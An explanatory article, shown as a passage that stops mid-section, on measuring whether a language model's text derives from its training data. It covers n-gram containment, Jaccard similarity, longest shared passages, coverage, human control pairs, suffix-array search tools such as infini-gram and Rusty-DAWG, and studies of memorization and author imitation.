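# Testing whether a language model's writing derives from its training data: n-gram overlap, longest shared passages and human control pairs

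## What it means for a model's text to derive from its training data

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers build it from a very large body of existing writing, called the training data, which typically includes web pages, encyclopedia articles and books. People often want to know whether a story or poem the model writes borrows from particular texts in that data. Investigators usually test this by counting the word sequences the new text shares with older ones, finding the longest passage they have in common, and comparing the results with those for texts that people wrote independently of each other.

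A model's text derives from a source in its training data if the text would have been different without that source. This is a claim about causes, and shared wording is only evidence for it. The distinction can matter in disputes over copyright and authorship. Music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic have listed 500 requests for song lyrics that they say produced near-identical copies, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). In *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), the research institute Ai2 recounts how a student took a prize-winning story that readers had called machine-written and found phrases from it in older web text. However, the prize's organisers reviewed drafts and notes and concluded that its winners had not used AI, as Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*.

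### How a model writes, and what it can memorize

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller amounts for "your" and "that". The program picks one word, usually by a random draw that favours more probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The phrase is most of the title of a Douglas Adams novel, so a model whose training data includes the title often enough will tend to complete it. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though most tokens in English are roughly whole words.

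The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to the mathematician Claude Shannon's guessing game. In the game, a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each mistake. In training, the model predicts up to trillions of tokens in the same way. After its predictions, the training software slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely next time.

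The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates training with two lines. Training on a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England, I suppose" makes the model slightly more likely to write "people" after "There are few". Training on Lemony Snicket's line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book" then shifts the weights slightly towards "sights". After a great many such shifts, the weights mostly encode general tendencies, such as which nouns can follow "There are few" and how a wry sentence continues, so the model can combine phrases in ways that nobody has written before.

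The same arithmetic can also make a model memorize a specific passage. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Copyright Office quotes, write that the patterns a model learns "can be highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an example of a highly specific pattern. Chomsky designed it to be grammatical nonsense, so a general knowledge of English gives no reason to expect "green" after "colorless". In a test the Office describes, Meta's model Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 20% and every later word more than 90%. Duplicates in the training data, repeated training on the same example and unusual content all seem to affect how much a model memorizes.

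Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce sequences from its training data, but researchers define it in different ways. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists definitions that require an exact match, definitions that accept an approximate one, and others based on how well the model predicts a text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a sequence as memorized when the model gives it an unusually high probability, whether or not it ever appears in the output. It reports evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, even with the preceding fifty tokens as a prompt.

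Whether a text derives from training data is a separate question from whether the model that wrote it memorized that data. A model may have memorized a novel and still write a story that takes nothing identifiable from it. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often pick up facts and styles without memorizing word for word any document that contains them. A story may therefore take its style from one author without sharing a sentence with that author's books.

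### The vocabulary of overlap

To introduce the measures, suppose an older novel contains "She left the lamp on the landing burning until her brother came home" and a model's story contains "He found the lamp on the landing broken, and her brother came home alone".

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words (or tokens), so "the lamp on" is a 3-gram. The model's sentence has fourteen words and therefore twelve 3-grams. Five of those also occur in the novel's sentence, so the *n-gram overlap* is five in twelve. The *longest shared passage* is the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts have in common, here the five words "the lamp on the landing". Computer scientists call it the longest common substring.

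*Coverage* is the share of a text's words that lie inside at least one matching passage of a stated minimum length. If a 14-word text has two matching passages, "the lamp on the landing" and "her brother came home", both count with a minimum of four words, and coverage is 9/14, or 64%. With a minimum of five, only the first counts, and coverage falls to 36%. A coverage figure is therefore of little use without the minimum length.

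A *reference corpus* is the large body of text in which an investigator looks for matches, for instance a million web pages searched for "her brother came home". Ideally it is the real training data. Ai2 publishes the data behind its Olmo models, but most companies keep theirs private, so researchers need a stand-in. Aerni, Rando and colleagues used ten terabytes of public web text from before March 2022 in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). A stand-in misses private sources and newer pages, so the matches found in it are a lower bound on those in the real training data.

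A *control pair* is two texts known not to borrow from each other. If two strangers each write a story about a sister waiting up at night, and both write "came home", their overlap score measures how much overlap arises without copying.

*Mosaic composition* means assembling a text from many short or reworded fragments of different sources. The model's sentence would be a mosaic if "the lamp on the landing" came from one novel and "her brother came home" from another. Neither phrase is long enough to stand out. According to Ai2, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict the next word largely stops it from repeating long passages, but it still occasionally repeats shorter phrases.

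### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says a model "copied" may mean that its text shares unusual wording with one suspected source, that much of its text already exists in earlier writing, or that its training data caused the match. These claims need different tests, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

To test a suspected source, an investigator measures the n-gram overlap and longest shared passage between it and the model's text, then does the same for control pairs. This doesn't require access to the model. Overlap suggests derivation only if it is unusual. Aerni and colleagues examined fifty-character matches and found that length alone doesn't reliably separate unusual passages from common phrases. A Llama model produced "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. GPT-4o produced a fragment about microwaves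 whose frequency "matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages.

Coverage measures how much of a text appears anywhere in a reference corpus of earlier writing. Aerni and colleagues measured it for eleven commercial and open models on ordinary writing tasks, counting only passages of at least fifty characters that also appear on the web. Such passages made up between 7% and 15% of the output, depending on the model. Coverage was much lower for fiction than for explanation, and half of the texts generated from story prompts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts contained no such passage. Coverage does not identify a text's source. Some outputs in the study matched the web almost completely because they joined long snippets from several pages.

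Neither comparison shows whether the training data caused the model's text. The cleanest test would be to train the model once with the suspected source and once without it, and see what changes. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition of this kind, which compares the average accuracy on a text between models trained with it and models trained without it. Retraining a very large model for every suspected source is hardly practical, so researchers look for substitutes. Cooper and colleagues compare the probability a model gives to text from its training data with the probability it gives to similar text that dates from after training ended, which it cannot have memorized.

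A model's text can match its training data without deriving from it. If a user pastes a page into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the output matches the page perfectly because the model copied it from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave a version of Ai2's model OLMo 2 this kind of prompt for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model reproduced both sets at the same rate. Many chatbots also run web searches while they write, so a matching sentence may come from a page the system just fetched.

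A shared passage can also mislead when both texts quote the same earlier source. Suzanne Collins's novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A generated story that quotes the same lines would share a long passage with the novel, but might not derive from it.

Every sentence a model writes depends on its training data as a whole, because without training the output would be gibberish. Asking whether the training data caused a sentence is therefore only meaningful when the question concerns a particular training text. Even then, removing that text may not change the output. The opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* appears on so many web pages that a model trained without the novel itself could probably still recite it.

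### Why human writing overlaps too

Human writing also repeats short word sequences from earlier text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, compared human-written text from a Wikipedia collection with the rest of the collection. About 94% of the text's two-word runs and 69% of its three-word runs already occurred there. For runs of more than six words, the models of the time were more novel than the human text. A test that used short n-grams and no human text for comparison would have found apparent copying almost everywhere in the models' output.

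Much of this overlap is idiom, but genre adds its own formulas. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, measured how much of a book consists of rare expressions, meaning phrases of five or more words that occur in no more than five other books in the Google Books index and nowhere in a large sample of the web. The average was 41.6% for top-selling self-published books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.2% for similar bestsellers with no AI text and 19.1% for award-winning fiction. The share in the AI books is therefore 4.4 or 22.5 percentage points higher, depending on which human-written books they are compared with.

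Quotation and human plagiarism also raise scores. Coincidence accounts for the rest of the overlap, especially over short stretches. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 fifty tokens from each of a set of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced exactly the next ten. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for about 1.84% of passages from articles newer than that data, because some sentences are predictable. Roughly a quarter of the matches on training passages were therefore not evidence of memorization. With fifty-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the matches on training passages were evidence of memorization.

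### The order of work

An investigator first fixes the length of the n-grams and the minimum length of a match, before looking at any scores, because choosing them later could produce almost any coverage figure. The investigator then searches a reference corpus to see whether the phrases that the text shares with its suspected source are rare or common. Next, the same procedure is applied to human-written controls that resemble the generated text in genre, length and subject. Without the control scores, no one can judge whether the overlap is larger than chance would give.

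A low score needs checking too, because paraphrase and mosaic composition can keep every match short even when text was borrowed. The investigator therefore runs the test on a positive control, a pair in which borrowing certainly happened, to see whether the test detects it. If the overlap holds up, the investigator rules out the prompt, a web search and a source common to both texts before attributing it to the training data. Interpretation comes last, because the same finding can matter differently to a critic weighing originality, an editor checking who wrote a story and a court applying copyright law.

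## Comparing a generated text with one suspected source

When a reader suspects that a generated text draws on a particular earlier one, such as a novel that a story seems to echo, a short program can compare the two. But the score depends heavily on how the investigator prepares the texts and which measure the program computes, so two honest people can get very different scores for the same pair.

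### Preparing the texts

An exact comparison treats "Clock" and "clock" as different words, and a stray comma can break a match, so investigators usually convert both texts to lowercase and remove the punctuation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) includes two copies of a 17-word sentence that begins "I left for California in 1979", one with a comma after the year and one without. If a program counts the comma as a separate item, the longest shared passage is the eleven words after the year. Without punctuation, all seventeen words match.

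Some researchers also reduce words to their stems, so that "whispered" matches "whispers". *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copyright risk in language models, does this for some of its scores. Each such step makes real borrowing easier to find but makes chance matches more common. It can also erase evidence, since an imitator may have copied a poet's odd capitals or line breaks. It therefore helps to keep an unaltered copy of both texts for checking the program's matches.

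The investigator also has to choose whether to measure matches in words, tokens or characters. Words are the easiest to interpret. Tokens are convenient for work on training data because models process text as tokens, but different models split words differently. Counting characters avoids having to decide where words begin, which helps with languages written without spaces, but a match can then stop in the middle of a word. One match listed by Aerni and colleagues ends with "exploration of the human cond". They estimate that fifty tokens span 150 to 200 characters, so a fifty-token match is three or four times as long as a fifty-character one.

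Names and quotations need separate treatment. Another match on the same list, from a Llama model, is "Robert De Niro, James Woods, and Elizabeth McGove". It reaches the fifty-character minimum but consists only of actors' names, and any two reviews of the same film might share it. The safest method is to replace each name or quotation with a marker that matches nothing. Deleting it can create false matches. For example, "he told Anna the truth" becomes "he told the truth", which may turn up in an unrelated book. However, a character's name that only one novelist has used can be better evidence than a long run of ordinary words. A careful investigator reports scores both with and without names.

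The comparison also has to exclude wording from the prompt, since the model may have copied it. For each match, Aerni and colleagues find the longest run of characters it shares with the prompt and subtract that run's length from the match's length. If a prompt contains a 40-character quotation and the model repeats it inside a 70-character match, 30 characters remain, so the match falls below the minimum of 50. If the match is 120 characters long, 80 remain, and all 120 count as reproduced, including the quotation.

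Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, strike out the prompt's words instead. Their program removes any part of a match that shares a run of at least five words with the instruction, then keeps only the remaining pieces that are long enough to count. This is stricter than subtraction. If a twelve-word match has five prompt words in the middle, the pieces on either side might be three and four words long, and both are dropped if the minimum is five words. Striking out can therefore lose some genuine borrowing, while subtraction can count some of the prompt's wording as reproduced. Liu and colleagues advise against striking out runs shorter than five words, because that would discard most of what the model wrote.

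An investigator with access to the model can also generate several texts from the same prompt, since the output varies. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular passages had been in a model's training data. They gave the model the first half of a passage, collected 50 continuations (100 for book passages) and compared each one with the real second half. In their tests on book passages, accuracy rose with the number of continuations, whichever measure they used.

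They favoured keeping the highest score from each set, reasoning that a model rarely reproduces an unfamiliar passage by accident. But the highest of 100 scores will usually exceed the highest of ten even when nothing has been memorized, so control texts need the same number of attempts. Extra samples are also less useful when the dispute is about one finished story, because they show what the model tends to write from a given prompt but don't change the story's own overlap with the suspected source.

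The randomness setting, called temperature, seems to matter in some tests and not in others. Hallinan and colleagues got their best results near 1.0, where the model draws words according to its unaltered probabilities. Aerni and colleagues compared 0.7 with zero, where the model always takes the most probable word, and found almost no difference in the average share of text that matched the web. These results are compatible because Hallinan and colleagues were looking for the one attempt in a hundred that recovers a passage, which variety helps with, while Aerni and colleagues averaged over ordinary outputs.

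### Five measures and one example

Suppose that sentence A comes from a generated story and sentence B from the suspected source:

A: "the old clock struck nine and the whole house held its breath"

B: "when the old clock struck nine she held her breath in the whole house"

A has twelve words and ten trigrams (3-grams), and B has fourteen words and twelve trigrams. They share four trigrams: "the old clock", "old clock struck", "clock struck nine" and "the whole house".

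*Containment* is another name for the n-gram overlap of one text with another. If S(A) is the set of different n-grams in A, the formula is:

C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

The numerator is the number of n-grams that appear in both sets. For the clock sentences, the containment of A is 4/10, or 40%. Plagiarism detection also uses this measure, and *Design a Persian Automated Plagiarism Detector (AMZPPD)* (2014) calls it the Clough & Stevenson metric. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses trigram containment to check that a paraphrase is actually worded differently from the original. It averages the containment with two other scores, one of which counts runs of five characters.

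Containment depends on the direction of the comparison. The containment of B is 4/12, or 33%, and the gap between the two directions can be very large when the texts differ in length. If a model copied a 500-word story out of a 100,000-word novel, the story's containment in the novel would be 100%, and the novel's in the story about 0.5%. Containment also ignores where the shared n-grams occur. A shared five-word passage contains three trigrams, so it adds as much to the score as three unrelated three-word idioms. The score is sensitive to small edits too, since changing one word in the middle of a copied sentence removes three matching trigrams.

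*Jaccard similarity* divides the shared n-grams by all the different n-grams in either text. *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) gives the formula as:

J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

The clock sentences have 10 + 12 − 4 = 18 different trigrams between them, so the score is 4/18, or 22%. It is the same whichever text comes first, which makes it convenient for texts of similar length. For the story copied out of a novel, the score would be about 0.5%, too low to reveal the copying.

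Lee and colleagues use Jaccard similarity to find near-identical web pages. Comparing every pair of pages in full would take too long, so they estimate the score with a method called MinHash. It converts each n-gram to a number using a fixed scrambling rule and keeps only the smallest numbers, so texts that share many n-grams end up with many of the same numbers. With their settings, the probability that the program selects a pair with Jaccard similarity s for closer inspection is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is more than 99% for s = 0.8 and about 0.04% for s = 0.5. This filter is good at finding copies of whole documents, but it would almost never select a novel that had borrowed a page.

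The *longest shared passage* here is five words, "the old clock struck nine". It is easy to explain and to check by eye. But it leaves out every other match, such as "the whole house", and one edit can shorten it sharply. If A had "bell" in place of "clock", it would drop from five words to three.

The *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the clock sentences it is eight words long, "the old clock struck nine" followed by "the whole house". "Held" and "breath" are also in both sentences, but they come after the house in A and before it in B, so no common subsequence can include all ten words. Swapping "clock" for "bell" would lower the length only from eight to seven.

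Researchers usually turn this length into a score called ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures first designed for grading summaries. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) defines recall as the length divided by the number of words in the reference text, and precision as the length divided by the number of words in the generated text. With B as the reference, recall is 8/14, precision is 8/12, and the usual average of the two (the F-measure) is 62%. *Anchored Decoding* reports how many outputs score above 40%, and the clock pair would pass that threshold. Unrelated long stories may also score high, because a subsequence can have gaps of any size and so can string together "the", "she" and "and" from widely separated sentences.

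*Coverage* at a minimum length L is:

Cov(A, B) = (words of A inside a run of at least L words that also occurs in B) / (words in A)

If a match must be at least three words long, the clock and house passages both count, and coverage of A is 8/12, or 67%. With a five-word minimum, only the clock passage counts, and coverage is 5/12, or 42%. With a six-word minimum, coverage is zero.

Coverage is often the better choice for text that someone has copied and then adjusted. Lee and colleagues print two web advertisements for flights that are identical except for the places, months and numbers. The first has 45 words, counting the airport codes. The longest passage it shares with the second is 13 words long, but its coverage is 69%, because 31 of its words are in shared passages of at least five words.

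| Measure for the clock sentences | Result |
|---|---|
| Trigram containment of A | 4/10 (40%) |
| Trigram containment of B | 4/12 (33%) |
| Trigram Jaccard similarity | 4/18 (22%) |
| Longest shared passage | 5 words |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 words |
| Coverage of A, minimum three words | 8/12 (67%) |
| Coverage of A, minimum five words | 5/12 (42%) |
| Coverage of A, minimum six words | 0% |

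A critic could truthfully report that two-thirds of the generated sentence matches the source word for word, while a defender could report a similarity of 22%, or no matching passage of six words or more. A percentage therefore means little unless the investigator also gives the measure, the minimum match length and the text used as the denominator. These figures also miss what a reader would notice first, that both sentences have a clock striking nine, a house and held breath.

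Hallinan and colleagues tested which measures work best. They rated each one by the probability that a passage from the training data scores higher than a passage from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the 65-billion-parameter version of the model TÜLU, coverage reached 0.85 and the longest shared passage 0.80. Coverage did better on nearly every model and dataset. The clearest exception was a version of GPT-3.5 tested on book passages, where the longest shared passage, measured in words, reached 0.93 and coverage 0.91. The researchers suggest that coverage usually does better because it counts several matches and takes the length of the text into account.

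Those passages were short, however, and adjusting for length can hide copying in a long story. If a 4,000-word story contains one copied sentence of 40 words, coverage is only 1%, but the longest shared passage is still 40 words, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### How a program finds the longest shared passage

The standard method fills in a table with a row for each word of A and a column for each word of B. Each cell holds the length of the shared run that ends at that pair of words. If the words differ, the cell gets 0. If they are the same, the cell gets one more than its diagonal neighbour above and to the left, which holds the length of the run up to the previous word in both texts:

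T(i, j) = T(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of A is the same as word j of B; otherwise 0

The table for the clock sentences has 12 × 14 = 168 cells. Along one diagonal, the cells for "the", "old", "clock", "struck" and "nine" contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The next pair is "and" against "she", which gives 0. No cell is higher than 5, so the longest shared passage has five words. This method is a form of dynamic programming, because each step reuses an answer that the program already computed.

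Finding the longest common subsequence requires only one change to the rule. When two words differ, the cell takes the larger of the values above it and to its left, so a gap no longer resets the count. The bottom right cell then gives the subsequence's length, 8.

The number of table cells to fill is the product of the two lengths. Comparing a 1,000-word story with a 100,000-word novel takes 100 million cells, which an ordinary computer can fill in seconds. It can discard each row after using it, so memory isn't a problem. But every additional suspected book needs its own table, which makes the method impractical at the scale of the web.

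For larger jobs, programmers use a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every ending of a text. For "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs twice begins two neighbouring entries. The longest such string here is "ana", which begins both "ana" and "anana". To compare two texts, the program joins them with a separator and looks for neighbours from different texts that share an opening. In the clock example, four neighbouring entries begin with "the". Two start "the old clock struck nine", one from each sentence, and two start "the whole house".

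The time needed to build such a list grows in proportion to the length of the text. Lee and colleagues processed four gigabytes of Wikipedia in 2.3 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores, but their list for a 350-gigabyte web collection took up 1.5 terabytes of storage.

### Measuring how much of a book comes out

Coverage normally describes a generated text, but Liu and colleagues use it to describe the source. Their measure, *book memorization coverage* (bmc@k), is the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in runs of at least k words, pooled over many generations.

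The program takes 100 generations for each instruction and looks for matches of at least k words between each generation and the entire book, since a model sometimes produces text from a different part of the book than expected. It strikes out the instruction's own wording as described above and drops any remaining piece shorter than k words. It then marks the remaining matches on a single copy of the book. The score is the number of marked words divided by the number of words in the book.

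Suppose the fourteen words of sentence B are a whole book and k is three. Sentence A, as the first generation, marks eight words: "the old clock struck nine" and "the whole house". A second generation, "for a moment she held her breath", marks four more. The score is 12/14, or 86%, although neither generation alone has more than eight of the book's words in matching runs. If the instruction had included "the old clock struck nine", those five words would not count, and the score would be 7/14, or 50%.

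This makes bmc@k a measure of what a model can reproduce over many attempts, not of how much any one story copies. A 500-word story copied whole from a long novel would barely raise the score, and a high score could come from hundreds of generations that each contain a few matching phrases. Pooling also collects chance matches. For a book and unrelated generations, bmc@5 averages about 11%, compared with 0.9% for two unrelated books.

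Because longer copies matter more in law, Liu and colleagues also report the longest unbroken stretch of marked words in the book, the longest match within a single generation, and the number of separate matches of more than 20 words. The first can be much longer than the second. If one generation reproduces words 1 to 8 of a passage and another reproduces words 6 to 15, the marked stretch is fifteen words long, but the longest match within a single generation is ten.

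### Imitating a writer or copying from one

Pairwise measures can also separate imitation of a style from reuse of sentences. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested this with Amazon product reviews in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* The same design would work just as well for a novelist's short stories.

One study chose 100 reviewers with very consistent styles and split six reviews by each into two groups of three. Six models available in January 2026 each received one group, about 2,100 words, and were asked to write a new review in the same style about a different kind of product. One version of the prompt was simple, and the other added guidance on style and a strong instruction not to copy. A program that compares writing styles then tested whether the reviewer could have written the new review. It accepted 32.5% of the reviews by Gemini 3 Pro and no more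 than 2.5% of those by any other model.

Gupta and Ishihara then checked whether Gemini had reused the reviews in its prompt. They counted generated sentences that exactly matched a sentence in those reviews. They also computed trigram Jaccard similarity between sentences, took each reviewer's highest value and averaged across reviewers. As a baseline, they compared each person's two groups of reviews with each other, because people repeat themselves too.

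| Text compared with the person's reviews | Exact sentence matches (simple / detailed prompt) | Mean highest Jaccard (simple / detailed prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's other reviews | 58 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 / 690 | 0.917 / 0.902 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 / 17 | 0.226 / 0.269 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 / 47 | 0.288 / 0.280 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 / 3 | 0.146 / 0.159 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 / 1 | 0.294 / 0.095 |
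| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 / 2 | 0.218 / 0.089 |

Gemini seemed good at imitating the reviewers largely because it copied them. Its average highest score was above 0.9, which means that, for most reviewers, at least one generated sentence was nearly or exactly identical to one of theirs. Telling the models not to copy worked well for GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok but made little difference to Gemini. The other five models reused fewer whole sentences than the reviewers did, so their few matches might have looked suspicious without that baseline.

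In one pair, a reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The sentences share five of their ten distinct trigrams, so their Jaccard score is 0.5, and their longest shared passage is seven words. Most readers would call that copying with one detail changed. Some of the exact matches are weaker evidence than they look, because thousands of people might write something like "happy with this purchase I would buy this again".

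The baseline isn't quite comparable with the models' scores. It compares one set of three human reviews with another, while each generated review is compared alone with three, so the human texts had more chances to produce a match. Gupta and Ishihara also picked reviewers for their consistency, which probably raises the baseline further. Both points make Gemini's result more striking and the other models' low scores less so. The study also tests copying from reviews included in the prompt, so its scores could not show that a model had taken anything from its training data.

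### How long a match has to be

Every measure that counts matching passages needs a minimum match length. Common choices are five words, fifty characters and fifty tokens.

Liu and colleagues use five words for their main results and support the choice with the unrelated-book controls mentioned above. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, also start at five words when they illustrate their method, which compares a text with the whole web. They add up the share of unmatched words over a range of minimum lengths, so the result doesn't depend on a single length. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark for the creativity of language models, averages that share over every minimum length from five to twelve words. If B were the only text to search, sentence A would score about 95% for originality, because it has a match at a minimum of five words but none at any higher minimum.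 *Anchored Decoding* starts at six words, so its count of copied passages for the clock sentences would be zero.

Aerni and colleagues set the minimum match length at fifty characters, usually seven to ten words. Earlier studies that tried to extract training data had used fifty tokens, but people who use a chatbot normally get much less copied text, so a shorter minimum was more informative. Aerni and colleagues describe the length as a compromise because it still includes common phrases as well as rare ones. Almost every generated text contained a match of thirty characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of a hundred characters.

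The fifty-token minimum comes from Lee and colleagues, who needed a rule for deleting repeated text from training data. They calculated the probability that a run of tokens of a given length occurs again elsewhere in the data. Runs shorter than ten tokens recurred very often, and the probability curve bent at about ten. They then read matches of 25 tokens, found none where the repetition looked accidental, and doubled that length to leave a very large margin for error. Developers still use the fifty-token minimum. For example, *GneissWeb* (2025), a recipe for preparing training data, deletes repeats at that length.

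Fifty tokens is a poor default for finding borrowed phrases in a story. A rule for deleting text has to be cautious because a false alarm destroys good data, but an investigator can examine some false alarms. The researchers who chose fifty tokens also read matches themselves, and their reading suggests that matches half as long were already reliable, at least in web pages and news.

A high minimum also rules out short works. In one of the collections that Lee and colleagues studied, 90% of the documents had fewer than fifty tokens, so even an exact copy of one could not count as a match. A haiku that a model reproduced word for word would be missed for the same reason. For short poems, an investigator needs a much lower minimum and has to check human-written poems to find out how often matches of that length occur by chance.

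## Searching a whole corpus for matching phrases

A reader may suspect that a story's sentences are not original but often cannot name a source. In that case, an investigator can search billions of documents for every phrase in the story and measure how much of its wording appears in them.

The measures are much like those for a pair of texts, but chance matches are far more common. Two unrelated novels share few six-word phrases, but a collection of trillions of words contains an enormous number that a text could match. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages, program code and other text. For each token in a set of human-written documents, the paper reports the longest run of tokens leading up to it that also occurs in 360 billion tokens of the Pile. The median run was six tokens long, even though the researchers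 had first removed Pile documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. A six-token match with such a large corpus is therefore normal in human writing and isn't a sign of borrowing.

### Which corpus to search

When a model's actual training data is public, a search can rule out copying as well as find it, because a phrase missing from the data can't have come from it. Such a search is possible for Ai2's first Olmo models, trained on Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens, and for the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

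For other models, a common stand-in is RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million documents (1.4 trillion tokens) modelled on the training data of Meta's first Llama model.

The coverage figure from a stand-in corpus is a lower bound on how much of the text exists in earlier writing, because adding the missing documents could create new matches but would never remove one. It may not be a lower bound on overlap with the training data, because the stand-in may also contain pages that the developer left out.

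### Counting a phrase among trillions of tokens

Comparing a story with 900 million documents one at a time would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues built a search engine, also called infini-gram, that uses a suffix array, the alphabetical list that the previous section illustrated with "banana". Their list uses tokens instead of letters.

Suppose the whole corpus is "the rain came and the rain went and the dog slept". The program takes each of the eleven words as a starting point and sorts these starting points alphabetically by the text that follows:

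| Entry | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | and the dog slept |
| 2 | 4 | and the rain went … |
| 3 | 3 | came and the rain … |
| 4 | 10 | dog slept |
| 5 | 2 | rain came and … |
| 6 | 6 | rain went and … |
| 7 | 11 | slept |
| 8 | 9 | the dog slept |
| 9 | 1 | the rain came … |
| 10 | 5 | the rain went … |
| 11 | 7 | went and the dog … |

The program stores only the numbers in the middle column and looks up the words in the corpus itself. Entries that begin with the same words are always next to each other, so the program can count "the rain" by finding only the first and last entries that begin with it.

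It finds them by repeatedly halving the list. The middle entry, number 6, begins "rain went", which comes before "the rain" in alphabetical order, so the program discards entries 1 to 6. The middle of the remaining five is entry 9, which matches. The program then searches on both sides and finds that entry 10 also matches but entries 8 and 11 don't. The phrase therefore occurs twice, at words 1 and 5.

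Searching a list of 1.4 trillion entries takes only about 41 halvings, and doubling the corpus adds one more. Infini-gram splits RedPajama into eight parts, searches them at the same time and adds up the counts. This takes about 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand. Phrase length hardly matters because most of the time is spent reading from disk, and each read loads thousands of bytes anyway. A marker between documents prevents matches that span two documents.

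Older systems stored a table of every n-gram and its count. For five-token phrases in RedPajama, such a table would take 28 terabytes and could not count six-token phrases. The infini-gram index takes about ten terabytes and covers phrases of every length. It uses two bytes for each token and five for each entry in its suffix array, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days.

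An investigator can add up counts from separate indexes, so Liu, Min and colleagues could combine Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and a web collection called C4 into a corpus of five trillion tokens. Some web pages are in several of these collections, which can make a rare phrase look more common than it is but doesn't affect whether a phrase is in the corpus. The index also gives the position of every match, so a program can retrieve the document containing it, as Ai2's tool OLMoTrace does for text generated by its Olmo models.

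A suffix array finds only exact matches, so an investigator who removes commas and capitals from a story before searching needs an index built from a corpus with the same changes. Liu, Min and colleagues also had to build a separate index for each model's way of splitting text into tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index of the raw characters, which removes the need for these separate indexes. Its software builds the index 18 times faster than the best earlier software for the same type of index and uses about a third of the memory.

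### Novelty at each phrase length

RAVEN, a set of analyses from McCoy and colleagues' 2021 study, is the best-known early test of this kind and predates these search engines. It measures novelty separately for each n-gram length. McCoy and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and to three smaller models. Runs of more than six words were new more often in the models' text than in human text, but short runs were new less often. Only 2% to 3% of the models' two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in human text. The models also occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

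Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They define a text's *n-novelty* as the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the corpus, which is one minus its n-gram overlap with the corpus.

They illustrate this with letters. The corpus consists of two documents, "hello" and "world", and the new text is "lloyd". One of its five letters, the y, is new. Two of its four letter pairs are new ("oy" and "yd"), as are two of its three triples and both of its runs of four. Plotted against length, the share of new runs rises from 20% to 100%. The curve can never fall, because any run that contains a new run is also new.

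Merrill and colleagues also record, at each position, the length of the longest run ending there that occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd", these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which average 1.4.

The search tool Rusty-DAWG turns the corpus into a network. It reads the new text one token at a time and follows a link for each token. If no link fits, it drops tokens from the front of the current match until one does. The search time therefore depends on the length of the new text, not the size of the corpus. But Rusty-DAWG needs about 29 bytes of storage per token, compared with infini-gram's seven.

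The eight Pythia models each wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, and these were compared with the Pile, the models' training data. The comparison texts were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date, because a quarter of the Pile's own validation documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with its training data.

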